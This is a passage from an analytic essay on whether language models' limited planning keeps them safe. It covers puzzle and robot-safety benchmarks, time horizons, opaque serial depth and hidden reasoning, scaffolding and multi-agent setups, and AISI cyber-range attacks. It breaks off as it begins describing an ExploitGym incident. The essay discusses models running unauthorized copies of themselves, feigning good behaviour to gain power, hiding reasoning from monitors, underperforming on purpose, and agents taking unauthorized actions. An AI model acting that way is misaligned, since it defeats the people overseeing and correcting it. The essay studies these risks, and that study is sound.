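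GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8% of the puzzles with bare instructions and 30% when the prompt demonstrated a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in total, and Llama solved none. These two models mostly failed by losing track of the board and making an illegal move. The researchers then allowed three more attempts per failed puzzle. Each attempt started from the last legal position, and the prompt included what had gone wrong and the number of moves in the shortest solution. This raised GPT-5-Thinking's score to 68%, but it took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle.

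In a final experiment, the researchers tracked the board for the model. They showed it the current position, the legal moves and its own previous move, asked for the best next move, made that move and asked again. No model solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking got stuck in a loop every time. GPT-5-mini made about 47 legal moves per puzzle but ended only about six moves closer to the goal.

A perfect player would have no trouble with this set-up, so the result does show a weakness. But each call starts afresh, without the record that agents in ordinary use keep of what they have done and intend to do. A model that has worked out a decent twelve-move plan can therefore make only the first move before it loses the rest, and on the next call it may find a different decent plan that starts by reversing that move.

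No one appears to have published a rerun of this test with 2026 models. The Sokoban tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' set are perhaps the closest substitute, since each push changes which later pushes are possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11 of the 45, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15, and the best classical planner solved 22. Across all eight domains, the total rose from 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SokoBench* (Monti, 2026) found that even on simplified Sokoban, performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves, and that giving the models planning tools helped only modestly.

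Two other studies had similar results. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed completely beyond a certain complexity. As the puzzles neared that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) tested separate parts of planning, such as naming the actions possible in a given situation. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%.

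Models are now strong at problems that a reliable procedure can solve, but still weak at those that require searching through many possibilities while keeping exact track of the situation. It's unclear how much this weakness protects anyone, because an agent that can run code could write a short program to solve the puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling didn't allow this because they wanted to study the model's own ability, but someone assessing the danger of a whole system has to consider the code too.

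### Does reasoning step by step count as planning?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that a model reasoning step by step chooses whatever looks best at each step, and that this can't produce good long plans however well the model judges each step.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. A route to the answer always existed. The experiment compared three ways of choosing the next link: taking the one with the highest score, keeping several promising routes going at once (beam search), and simulating what would follow from each link before choosing. The first two methods performed much worse on longer routes, while the third declined less.

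The researchers also planted traps, links that looked good at first but led to a poor result. The first two methods often took the trap at the first step. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all three methods did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all three failed. This is good evidence that early choices caused most of the poor results in this experiment.

They back this up with a proof. Imagine an agent at a fork that prefers left to right, based on a score that doesn't depend on what lies beyond. For any such preference, someone can design a world in which left leads to nothing and right leads to a prize worth *M*, with *M* as large as they like. The agent gets 0. Beam search doesn't help, because however many routes the agent keeps, the designer can add enough attractive dead ends to crowd out the good one. An agent that looks one step ahead sees the prize and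 goes right. (The designer can of course put the prize further away than the agent looks.)

The proof works, but it covers fewer systems than the title suggests. It applies to agents that act on a score for the next step alone, and Wang and colleagues assume by definition that language models reasoning in text are agents of this kind. But a chain of thought can also contain lookahead. For example, a model can write that going left would leave it stuck, and then go right. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards this. The main comparison in their paper uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without such training, and the larger GPT-4o, both from 2024. No one seems to have published a rerun of their test on newer reasoning models, but those models solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, which contain many steps that look good and turn out badly.

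Wang and colleagues' remedy, FLARE, may matter more for safety than their diagnosis. FLARE simulates several possible futures, uses the outcomes to score the available actions, takes only the next action, and then plans again. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often beat GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. If a model is harmless only because it lacks foresight, a programmer can use a method like FLARE to supply that foresight without retraining the model.

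### How long a task can a model finish?

Puzzles isolate planning, but they are unlike the work people give to agents. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve showing how the chance of success changes with the time a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

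METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, more than twice as fast as the longer-run rate cited earlier. Later estimates by several organisations put the doubling time nearer four months.

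A model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and most employers want better reliability than that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. With a gap that size, the type of curve METR used puts the odds of success at roughly the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. The odds are therefore about four to one for a 15-minute task, and the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less.

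On the same curve, the model has a 20% chance of completing a task of about four hours. If a failed attempt has no consequences and attempts are independent, five tries give it a 67% chance of at least one success. How long a plan a model can carry out therefore depends heavily on whether it can try again. Reliability matters much more when the first mistake would set off an alarm. It is also improving. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

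METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because the best models have reached the limit of the test. It also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Not having a reliable measurement of the strongest models weakens any argument that they are safe because they can't plan well enough.

The tasks reward knowledge and coding skill as well as planning. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, depends less on what a model already knows. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, which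 it considers the fair way to compare models. The same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

Anyone who had taken the March score as evidence of a lasting inability would have been wrong within six months.

Progress on real research looks slower. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat while other measures were climbing. One plausible explanation is that benchmark tasks define success clearly, whereas researchers must also decide what to aim for and notice when an apparent result is wrong. A large harmful plan would pose much the same difficulties. If Naam is right, time horizons overstate how far a model could carry such a plan. This is probably the best current evidence that weak planning still protects people,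 but it rests on Naam's interpretation of tests from a single company.

### Does bad planning make a model safe?

All of these tests measure whether a plan works. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) also test whether it hurts anyone. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks for robots in homes, hospitals and other places.

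In one test, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. The model receives a formal description of the situation, including the child's presence, the goal and the available actions, but not the rule for what counts as dangerous. A hidden counter starts at zero and goes up if the robot puts the knife on the table while the child is there. Putting the knife in a drawer doesn't raise it. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. A program can check this exactly, so no other language model is needed to judge the plan.

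The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but produced dangerous plans on 28.3% (28.7% in the paper's main text). GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, planned almost as well and was the safest model overall, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous. Just over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's workable plans were dangerous.

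To separate skill from caution, Zhang and colleagues also scored plans that didn't work. Their program plays out the whole plan, adjusting the situation whenever a step would be impossible, and checks whether the counter moves. They call the share of plans that avoid danger in this way "safety intention", although it measures what a plan does and not what anyone meant. Across all 23 models, a simple formula fits closely:

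share of tasks done safely ≈ share of tasks done × safety intention

Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of tasks completed by about 27 percentage points but raised safety intention by only 4.5 points. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because they completed more tasks overall.

This lets us test whether a model that plans badly is therefore safe. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, produced a workable plan on 0.5% of tasks, so it can't have produced a workable dangerous plan on more than 0.5%. In that sense, bad planning does protect people, but only because nearly all of the model's plans fail, whether harmless or dangerous. From the published figures, turning on reasoning mode in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised the share of tasks with a safe plan from about 19% to 56%, and the share with a workable dangerous plan from about 33% to 43%. The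 model became both more useful and more dangerous, and its developers didn't need to give it a harmful goal.

Even very bad planning offers less protection than it seems to. DESPITE doesn't count an unworkable plan as dangerous, but a real robot might carry out the first four steps, and leave a knife beside a child, before the fifth fails. When the program played out Llama 3.2 3B's plans in full, about 59% triggered a danger.

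The instructions in DESPITE were harmless, so the models' dangerous plans are evidence of carelessness. In one example, a cleaning robot pours liquid onto a rag before wiping a television, so the rag may drip on the screen. In another, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. The safe plan typically takes only one more action than the dangerous one. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to the descriptions, GPT-5-mini still completed nearly every task, but its safety score fell by 22.9 percentage points.

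The percentages should be read with care, because the interrupted service counts as a failure just as a burn does. DeepSeek-V3.1 drafted the danger rules, and human reviewers then rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automated checks. Typical plans are only about five actions long, far short of a dangerous autonomous plan as defined earlier. The harm here is closer to the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents, in which ordinary competence and one overlooked condition were enough to cause damage.

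The benchmark also couldn't identify a model with bad intentions. A careless planner leaves the knife on the table because it hasn't thought about the child, and a malicious one might leave it there to hurt the child, but both get the same score. Telling the models the danger rule might separate them, since the careless planner would probably then use the drawer, while the malicious one would have learned which action causes harm.

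## How far can a model plan without writing its reasoning down?

Reading how a model arrived at its plan would make it easier to tell a careless planner from a malicious one than it was in the robot tests. A model whose reasoning never mentions the child probably overlooked the danger, while reasoning that includes where the child will be standing points to something worse than carelessness.

If a model can't make long plans without writing them down, monitoring what it writes works even if the model plans well and has harmful goals. But a model that writes its reasoning only out of habit could stop doing so in the next round of training, or write down only the harmless parts and do the rest internally.

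Researchers have estimated how much planning fits into a single forward pass. Calculations give numbers in the thousands, but the best-controlled experiment on current models gives numbers below ten.

### Counting the steps between readable words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat everything a model does to answer a prompt as one large circuit, in which each new token feeds into later passes. They mark the points in the circuit that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that runs from one readable point to another without passing through a third. Each operation either makes a simple change to one number or combines two, for example by adding them.

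The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network and whose size is at most a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that size limit, a giant table listing the network's output for every possible input would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, so the published figures are upper bounds on its depth.

Their small example is a network with one input number, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output number:

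- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The four units work at the same time, so this takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four incoming numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and again replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

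The total is 9. If each layer had a thousand units instead of four, the total would rise only to 25, because adding a thousand numbers in pairs takes ten rounds instead of two.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of openly available models. The bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so with 27 times the parameters, the bound is only about 2.6 times as high.

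All of this depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Under their rule, a token counts as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developers must also not have added new symbols without a meaning people can understand, or retrained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else.

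A company can check these conditions before it trains a model, so opaque serial depth is useful for deciding what to build. But ordinary reinforcement learning never changes a model's opaque serial depth, even if it turns the model's written reasoning into gibberish. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow that reasoning.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, in which ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the width is the length of the list of numbers that the network keeps for each token:

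depth ≈ layers × (4 × ⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer computes several sums over lists about as long as the model's width, and another sum over the tokens in the text. The 17 accounts for the rest of the depth.

For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole network contributes 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text would add 60 steps and doubling the width would add 240, but doubling the number of layers would double the total.

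The two groups' figures can't be compared directly because Sheffield and colleagues let a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one of their gates can do the work of several of DeepMind's. Their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's figure for the same model.

By either method, the depth of standard transformers grows slowly. In open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use for each token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double every three to four years. METR's time horizon has been doubling every three to four months. Developers have got most of their extra consecutive steps by letting models write more, and as long as that continues, the extra steps pass through text. (Other designs could raise the depth much faster.)

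### Why depth does not measure skill

A bound on depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but it doesn't show whether the model can plan within that limit.

A single pass is also shorter than the figures suggest. In the worked example, most of the 86 steps in each layer are rounds of addition. If the model moved from one fact to a related one in each layer, it would make 60 such moves in a pass, not 5,160.

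Some opaque serial depth can't contribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But the table has only 16 numbers and the procedure contains nothing the model learned, so the model couldn't use these steps for hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting them a flaw in their definition.

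Depth can also lead us to underestimate how far a model can plan, because a network that works in parallel can look many steps ahead with few layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved this for finding a route on a map where one-way links join the places. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, a transformer can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links ahead when it chooses the next turn. That is 129 links for ten layers and more than 131,000 for twenty. The network joins short routes into longer ones, using the doubling method described earlier. This requires a lot of width. Even in their basic two-layer design, the list of numbers for each token grows in proportion to the number of places on the map.

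*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a simplified transformer. With *L* layers, the transformer can work out which points in a network are connected as long as no two connected points are more than 3^*L* links apart. With eight layers, the limit is 6,561 links.

These results mostly concern what suitable weights could do. An eight-layer transformer that somebody actually trained on a similar problem managed three.

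### Tracing a line back to the centre

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) ran that experiment in *The Depth Ceiling*. They wanted a task that a model could solve only by looking several steps ahead, and they wanted to control the exact number of steps.

The task uses a star graph, which is like a railway map with several lines running out from a central station, all with the same number of stops. Each stop is labelled with a random number. The model gets a shuffled list of every pair of neighbouring stops, along with the central station and the last stop on one of the lines. It has to give the first stop on the way there.

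A model can't find the answer by studying the stops near the centre, because every line looks the same from there. The simplest method is to work back from the far end. One slip lists the last stop and the stop before it, another lists that stop and the one before it, and so on to the centre. The model has to trace the whole line, because a stop halfway along doesn't show which line it is on. Xu and colleagues left out lines with only two stops, because the answer would then be on the same slip as the last stop.

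The researchers trained each model on lines of a single length and told it only the correct first stop, not the route. The models had to answer immediately. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it without further training. They switched off its reasoning and tried it both with and without three solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Training examples | Longest line on which it beat guessing |
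|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (8 layers) | 100,000 | 3 stops |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, three examples in prompt | None | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in prompt | None | 7 |

The standard for beating chance was generous, because a model had to do clearly better than guessing on maps with only one of the line counts tested (two, three, four, five or ten). Qwen3 32B passed at five stops because it solved nearly all the maps with four or five lines, though it did no better than chance on the others. GPT-5.4, given examples, averaged 0.63 at six stops on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

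The small transformer did no better at four stops with 16 or 32 layers than with eight, even though the extra layers raised its opaque serial depth.

The task became easy when the models wrote down the route. Xu and colleagues trained the larger open models to write it out from the last stop back to the centre, and the models converged after about 20 training updates. They then solved almost every map, even with 20 stops per line.

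The evidence is weaker than it looks for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that scale alone does little for hidden planning. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, the number OpenAI recommends, and its results were erratic. With five stops per line, it solved maps with two, three, five and ten lines but failed completely on maps with four. That looks more like bad luck in training than a fixed limit. In the one test with examples that both OpenAI models took under the same conditions, the model from August 2024 managed lines of up to four stops, and the one from March 2026 managed up to seven. Without examples, the maximum rose only from four to five. The experiment includes no model newer than GPT-5.4.

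### Finding a method and carrying it out

*The Depth Ceiling* reports that models trained directly on lines of six, seven or eight stops never beat guessing, but some models trained on five stops beat guessing on all three longer lengths. These models could therefore carry out the method on eight stops, at least some of the time, even though training on eight stops had failed to teach it to other models.

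A combination lock is difficult in the same way. Anyone who knows the combination can open it in seconds, but someone who has four of the five digits right gets no sign of it. Training makes small changes that improve the score, and a model that can trace half a line scores no better than one that guesses. Some models still found the complete method with five stops, but none did with six.

The mistakes on longer lines support this explanation. The models often chose the right line but named a stop too far along it, as if they had stopped tracing before reaching the centre. This accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. So there is also a limit on carrying out the method, but it is higher than the limit on discovering it.

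If the obstacle is discovering the method, easier problems should help, because a model can learn the method on short routes and then extend it to longer ones. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) had already shown this with a six-layer network. The network was trained on 883 million route-finding problems, spread evenly over every distance up to 20 steps, and learned to choose the next step almost perfectly at every distance. Xu and colleagues say this line of work has shown models planning at least 15 steps without writing them down.

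Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the network did it. For each point on the map, it recorded which other points a traveller could reach from there, and each layer merged these records. This is essentially the doubling method from the theory, and the network learned it through ordinary training.

How well the network planned depended heavily on its training problems. When Saparov and colleagues used randomly generated maps, most problems needed only one or two steps, and the network didn't learn to handle longer ones reliably. A network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Larger maps were harder to learn, and extra parameters didn't help. The network had an advantage over a chatbot, because each token could use information from the tokens after it as well as those before it.

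Ye and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why the mix of training problems matters. In their simplified transformer, problems the network can solve push training towards the correct method, while problems it can't solve push training towards a crude shortcut, counting each point's connections. Too many hard problems can therefore stop a model from learning a method it is able to carry out.

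The shape of the map may also matter. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned almost perfectly to tell whether two points on a grid were connected, but struggled when the map consisted of separate chains. A star graph without its centre is a set of separate chains, so it may be unusually hard for a transformer, although Xu and colleagues regard the star graph as the easy end of the scale because it is so simple.

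A developer can also teach a model to plan in writing and then train it to plan without the writing. Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer to write out the whole route, then removed the written stops one at a time. It then solved six-stop maps without writing anything, twice the distance it had managed without this training, though only on maps with two lines. Companies have a commercial reason to do something similar, since shorter reasoning costs less to run. Opaque serial depth wouldn't reflect the improvement, because the network still has the same number of layers.

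Training on ordinary text probably lies between these experiments. The text contains problems of every length, so a model can build up from short ones. But people who publish the solution to a long problem usually show their working, so a model rarely has to produce a long solution without written steps. If so, models should be good at short hidden plans and poor at long ones, which is roughly what the tests show. A company that trained a model to reason without writing, on problems of increasing length, might get a very different result.

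### Looking for plans inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers looked for plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal numbers as the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal numbers already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green".

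This is planning as defined earlier, because the model chose the words in the middle of the line to suit its planned ending. It also shows that a model producing one token at a time can think beyond the next one. But the plan was simple, since the model only had to find a word that rhymed and made sense, then steer towards it over several forward passes. A plan can reach far ahead in the text with few dependent steps, and opaque serial depth limits only the number of those steps.

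*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding kind of lookahead in the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network is a transformer but not a language model, and it can choose a good move in a single pass, without the search that chess programs normally run. In positions that called for a combination of moves, its internal numbers contained information about its own later moves, and interfering with that information made it play worse. A simple program that read those numbers predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

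Leela's network trained on an enormous number of chess positions, and Saparov and colleagues' network trained on hundreds of millions of maps. Each learned to look ahead in one narrow area through intensive practice. A language model gets no comparable practice at, say, escaping from a data centre unless someone trains it on tasks that teach the same skills.

### Three and a half minutes of mathematics

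Star graphs and chess test how many steps a model can look ahead, but not how much useful work it can do without writing its reasoning down. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, used METR's method to estimate this by making models answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to solve half of the problems that take people that long.

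METR's January figure for the same model, with written reasoning and tools, was 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. METR's tasks were mostly software instead of mathematics, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Greenblatt found that the horizon without writing had been doubling about every nine months, much more slowly than METR's. If both trends are real, the gap between what models can do with and without writing has been widening, which is good for anyone who relies on the written reasoning.

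The estimate has several weaknesses. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical competitor, rather than timing people. Competition problems are also short and have definite answers, and models have seen many of them. A person who needs three minutes for a problem may spend most of that time on arithmetic that a model might do in parallel, or on trying to remember a formula that the model recalls at once. So a model that can do 3.5 minutes' worth of competition maths can't necessarily do 3.5 minutes' worth of planning how to deceive someone. The figure also describes a model that is almost a year old.

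Gould and colleagues made similar estimates for other models in *Think Fast* (June 2026). Sheffield and colleagues point out that in all such tests it is difficult to decide how hard to push the model. With too little encouragement, it may not try its best or may underperform on purpose, but a lot of extra training may teach it new skills, so that the test no longer describes the model people are using. *The Depth Ceiling* has the same problem, since GPT-5.4's result changed by two steps when the prompt contained three examples.

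### Which harmful plans would leave a trace?

Sheffield and colleagues argue that the most worrying plans need many consecutive steps of reasoning. Their examples include a model that runs unauthorised copies of itself inside the company that built it, and one that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. A network can compare many strategies in parallel, but it then has to pick one, find its flaws, fix them, and check whether the fixes cause new problems. If this takes more steps than fit into a forward pass, some of the reasoning has to go through the text the model writes.

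The argument is plausible for plans this complicated. Rearranging the move to Toronto after the consulate has returned the application would take far more than seven dependent steps, and a model would probably fail if it couldn't write its reasoning down. Attacking a well-defended company would be even harder.

Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful acts need much less planning. A model writing code could leave a security hole, and choosing where to put it might take no more lookahead than choosing a rhyme. A model could also recall a harmful plan instead of working it out. Descriptions of past break-ins and frauds are common in the text that models learn from, and a familiar plan needs few new steps until something unexpected happens. So the need to write reasoning down protects people best against plans that are both long and new.

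Monitoring a model's written reasoning also works only if the plan is recognisable in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models could succeed at a task only by writing out their reasoning, and testers tried to get them to evade a monitor reading it. The models struggled to complete the task and evade the monitor at the same time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that a transformer can in theory hide a calculation undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that enough training would teach a model to do this.

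A model's plan doesn't have to appear in its reasoning text. A model that can look only a few steps ahead might take one small, reasonable-looking step, see what happened, and then work out the next. Its earlier actions and their results are part of the text it reads on the next turn, so it can use them to keep track of the plan. Each decision might then require so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write any down. Someone who read the whole log could still notice where the actions were leading, even if no single entry stated the goal.

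## What changes when a model gets tools, memory and other agents?

Most useful agents decide their next step by reading their own log, so they rely on something outside the model. This can let an agent carry out plans that the model couldn't manage alone, just as a satnav lets a driver with no sense of direction cross Europe. The model itself is no better at planning, but we shouldn't count on its limits to make the agent fail.

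In many of the tests described so far, researchers banned code, made models answer immediately or wiped the record after every move, because they wanted to measure the model by itself. But people who use a model for real work give it whatever helps, so a limit that holds for the model alone may not hold for the whole system. How much each addition helps depends on which weakness it makes up for.

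### Guessing plans and checking them

Kambhampati, the sceptic whose group built PlanBench, has also proposed a method called LLM-Modulo for getting good plans from language models, even though he thinks they can't plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that the models contain rough knowledge of how things are done and are good at proposing plans, which other software should then check.

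Suppose the family moving to Toronto uses such a system. The model drafts a schedule, and separate programs check it, one for clashing dates, one for the budget and one for the visa rules. If the draft has the family giving notice on the flat before the visas arrive, the visa checker reports the problem, the software adds it to the prompt, and the model drafts again. This continues until every checker approves the plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts. The checkers have to be sound, meaning they never approve a plan that breaks the rules they cover.

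Even a poor planner can do well if it writes many drafts and a checker picks out the ones that work. If one draft in twenty works and the drafts are independent, the system has a 90% chance of finding a working plan within 45 drafts. The checker has to be accurate, though. If it approves 2% of the bad drafts, more than a quarter of the plans it approves will be bad.

A checker can't help if the model never proposes a plan that works. It also enforces only the rules it is given, so one given only the robot's goal would have approved leaving the knife on the table beside the child. For many plans, nobody can write the rules down, because the plan depends on something a program can't verify, such as whether a landlord will say yes. A person may then end up checking the plan. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), some work that claimed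 good planning relied on people prompting the model again until it produced a plan they accepted.

Computers are an exception. An agent attacking a computer system can often tell whether a step worked without extra checking, because a program runs or crashes and a password is accepted or rejected.

### Searching before acting

Tree search helps find better plans, whereas a checker only rejects bad ones. The software prompts the model for several possible next actions, predicts what each would lead to, scores the results and continues from the most promising. If a branch turns out badly, it goes back and tries another. FLARE, the method that let a small Llama model beat GPT-4o, looks ahead in a similar way.

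Search keeps a model from committing to a first step just because it looks good. But with three options per step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step plans, so the software has to discard most branches early, and if it scores them poorly, it will discard the good ones. The software also picks the plan with the best predicted result, which may be the plan whose prediction is most wrong. Searching through more plans gives it more chances to make that mistake.

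An agent can sometimes copy a program and try an action on the copy instead of predicting what the action will do. It usually can't do this with a server that belongs to someone else.

### Feedback, notes and the next run

Feedback after each action lets an agent correct a wrong prediction before building on it. METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4o gave an early sign of how much this kind of support might matter. METR staff reviewed about 150 of the agent's failures and estimated that around half looked fixable by further training or better scaffolding. They then chose ten failed attempts and removed one kind of mistake by hand, jumping to unsupported conclusions, after which four of the ten succeeded. The experiment was tiny and a person made the corrections, but it suggests that some of the inability measured in tests is easy to remove.

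Feedback helps an agent only if it arrives in time to act on. The agent gets immediate feedback on whether a command ran, but may never get any on whether someone believed its email.

A model can use notes to continue a plan from one session to the next, but it loses anything it didn't write down and treats any mistake in the notes as fact.

Notes may not be enough to carry out a dangerous plan, because a later run of the model has to read the plan and follow it. That run has different text in its context, and it may misread the plan, change it or refuse. If a harmful plan needs 20 sessions and each has a 10% chance of ending it by refusing, the plan has only about a 12% chance of being completed.

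The refusals probably aren't independent, which weakens this protection. Runs of the same model that read the same notes will tend to reach the same judgement. A record of earlier runs going along with a plan may also make the next run more willing to do so. And when later runs do change a plan, the new version isn't necessarily less harmful.

### What many copies add

If an agent working alone gives up or goes wrong, its plan can end there. A group of agents can carry on when one member fails, and if the members can talk to each other, the group can do things that none of them could do alone.

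Suppose a plan has three difficult steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of solving each one before its time runs out. One agent will complete the plan about once in a million attempts. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes it is about one in 800. If they share what they find, each step needs only one agent to solve it, so the group will almost certainly complete the plan, as long as there is time to attempt the steps in turn.

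Copies of the same model share blind spots, so the real gain is smaller than this. Copies can also interfere with each other, and one careless agent can alert the defenders to all of them.

Having many agents also weakens the argument about mistakes that can't be undone. If one agent tries something that wrecks its own run, the others can learn from it and choose differently, so the group can try experiments that would be reckless for an agent working alone.

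### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

AISI tests whether agents can combine such abilities on practice networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours, which is longer than METR's tasks can measure reliably.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it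 did in 3 of 10 attempts.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 of 10 attempts would mean getting past each step about 96% of the time, and finishing 6 of 10 would require only a slightly higher rate, about 98%. With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but the success on the second range makes that less likely.

The result depended partly on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Someone willing to pay for more tokens might therefore get further with the same model.

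The range was easier to attack than a real company's network because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems without further help, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. So the test shows that a model can carry out a long harmful plan when a person supplies the goal.

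AISI's tests on the live internet, which included the attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project, measured restraint as well as skill. In July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs. If those actions had been spread at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, so the actions were clustered. An agent that has overstepped once may be more likely to do it again, or a few situations may have made overstepping more likely. Either way, multiplying small chances of misconduct as if they were independent would misjudge how likely a run is to go badly wrong.

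### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case so far happened by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

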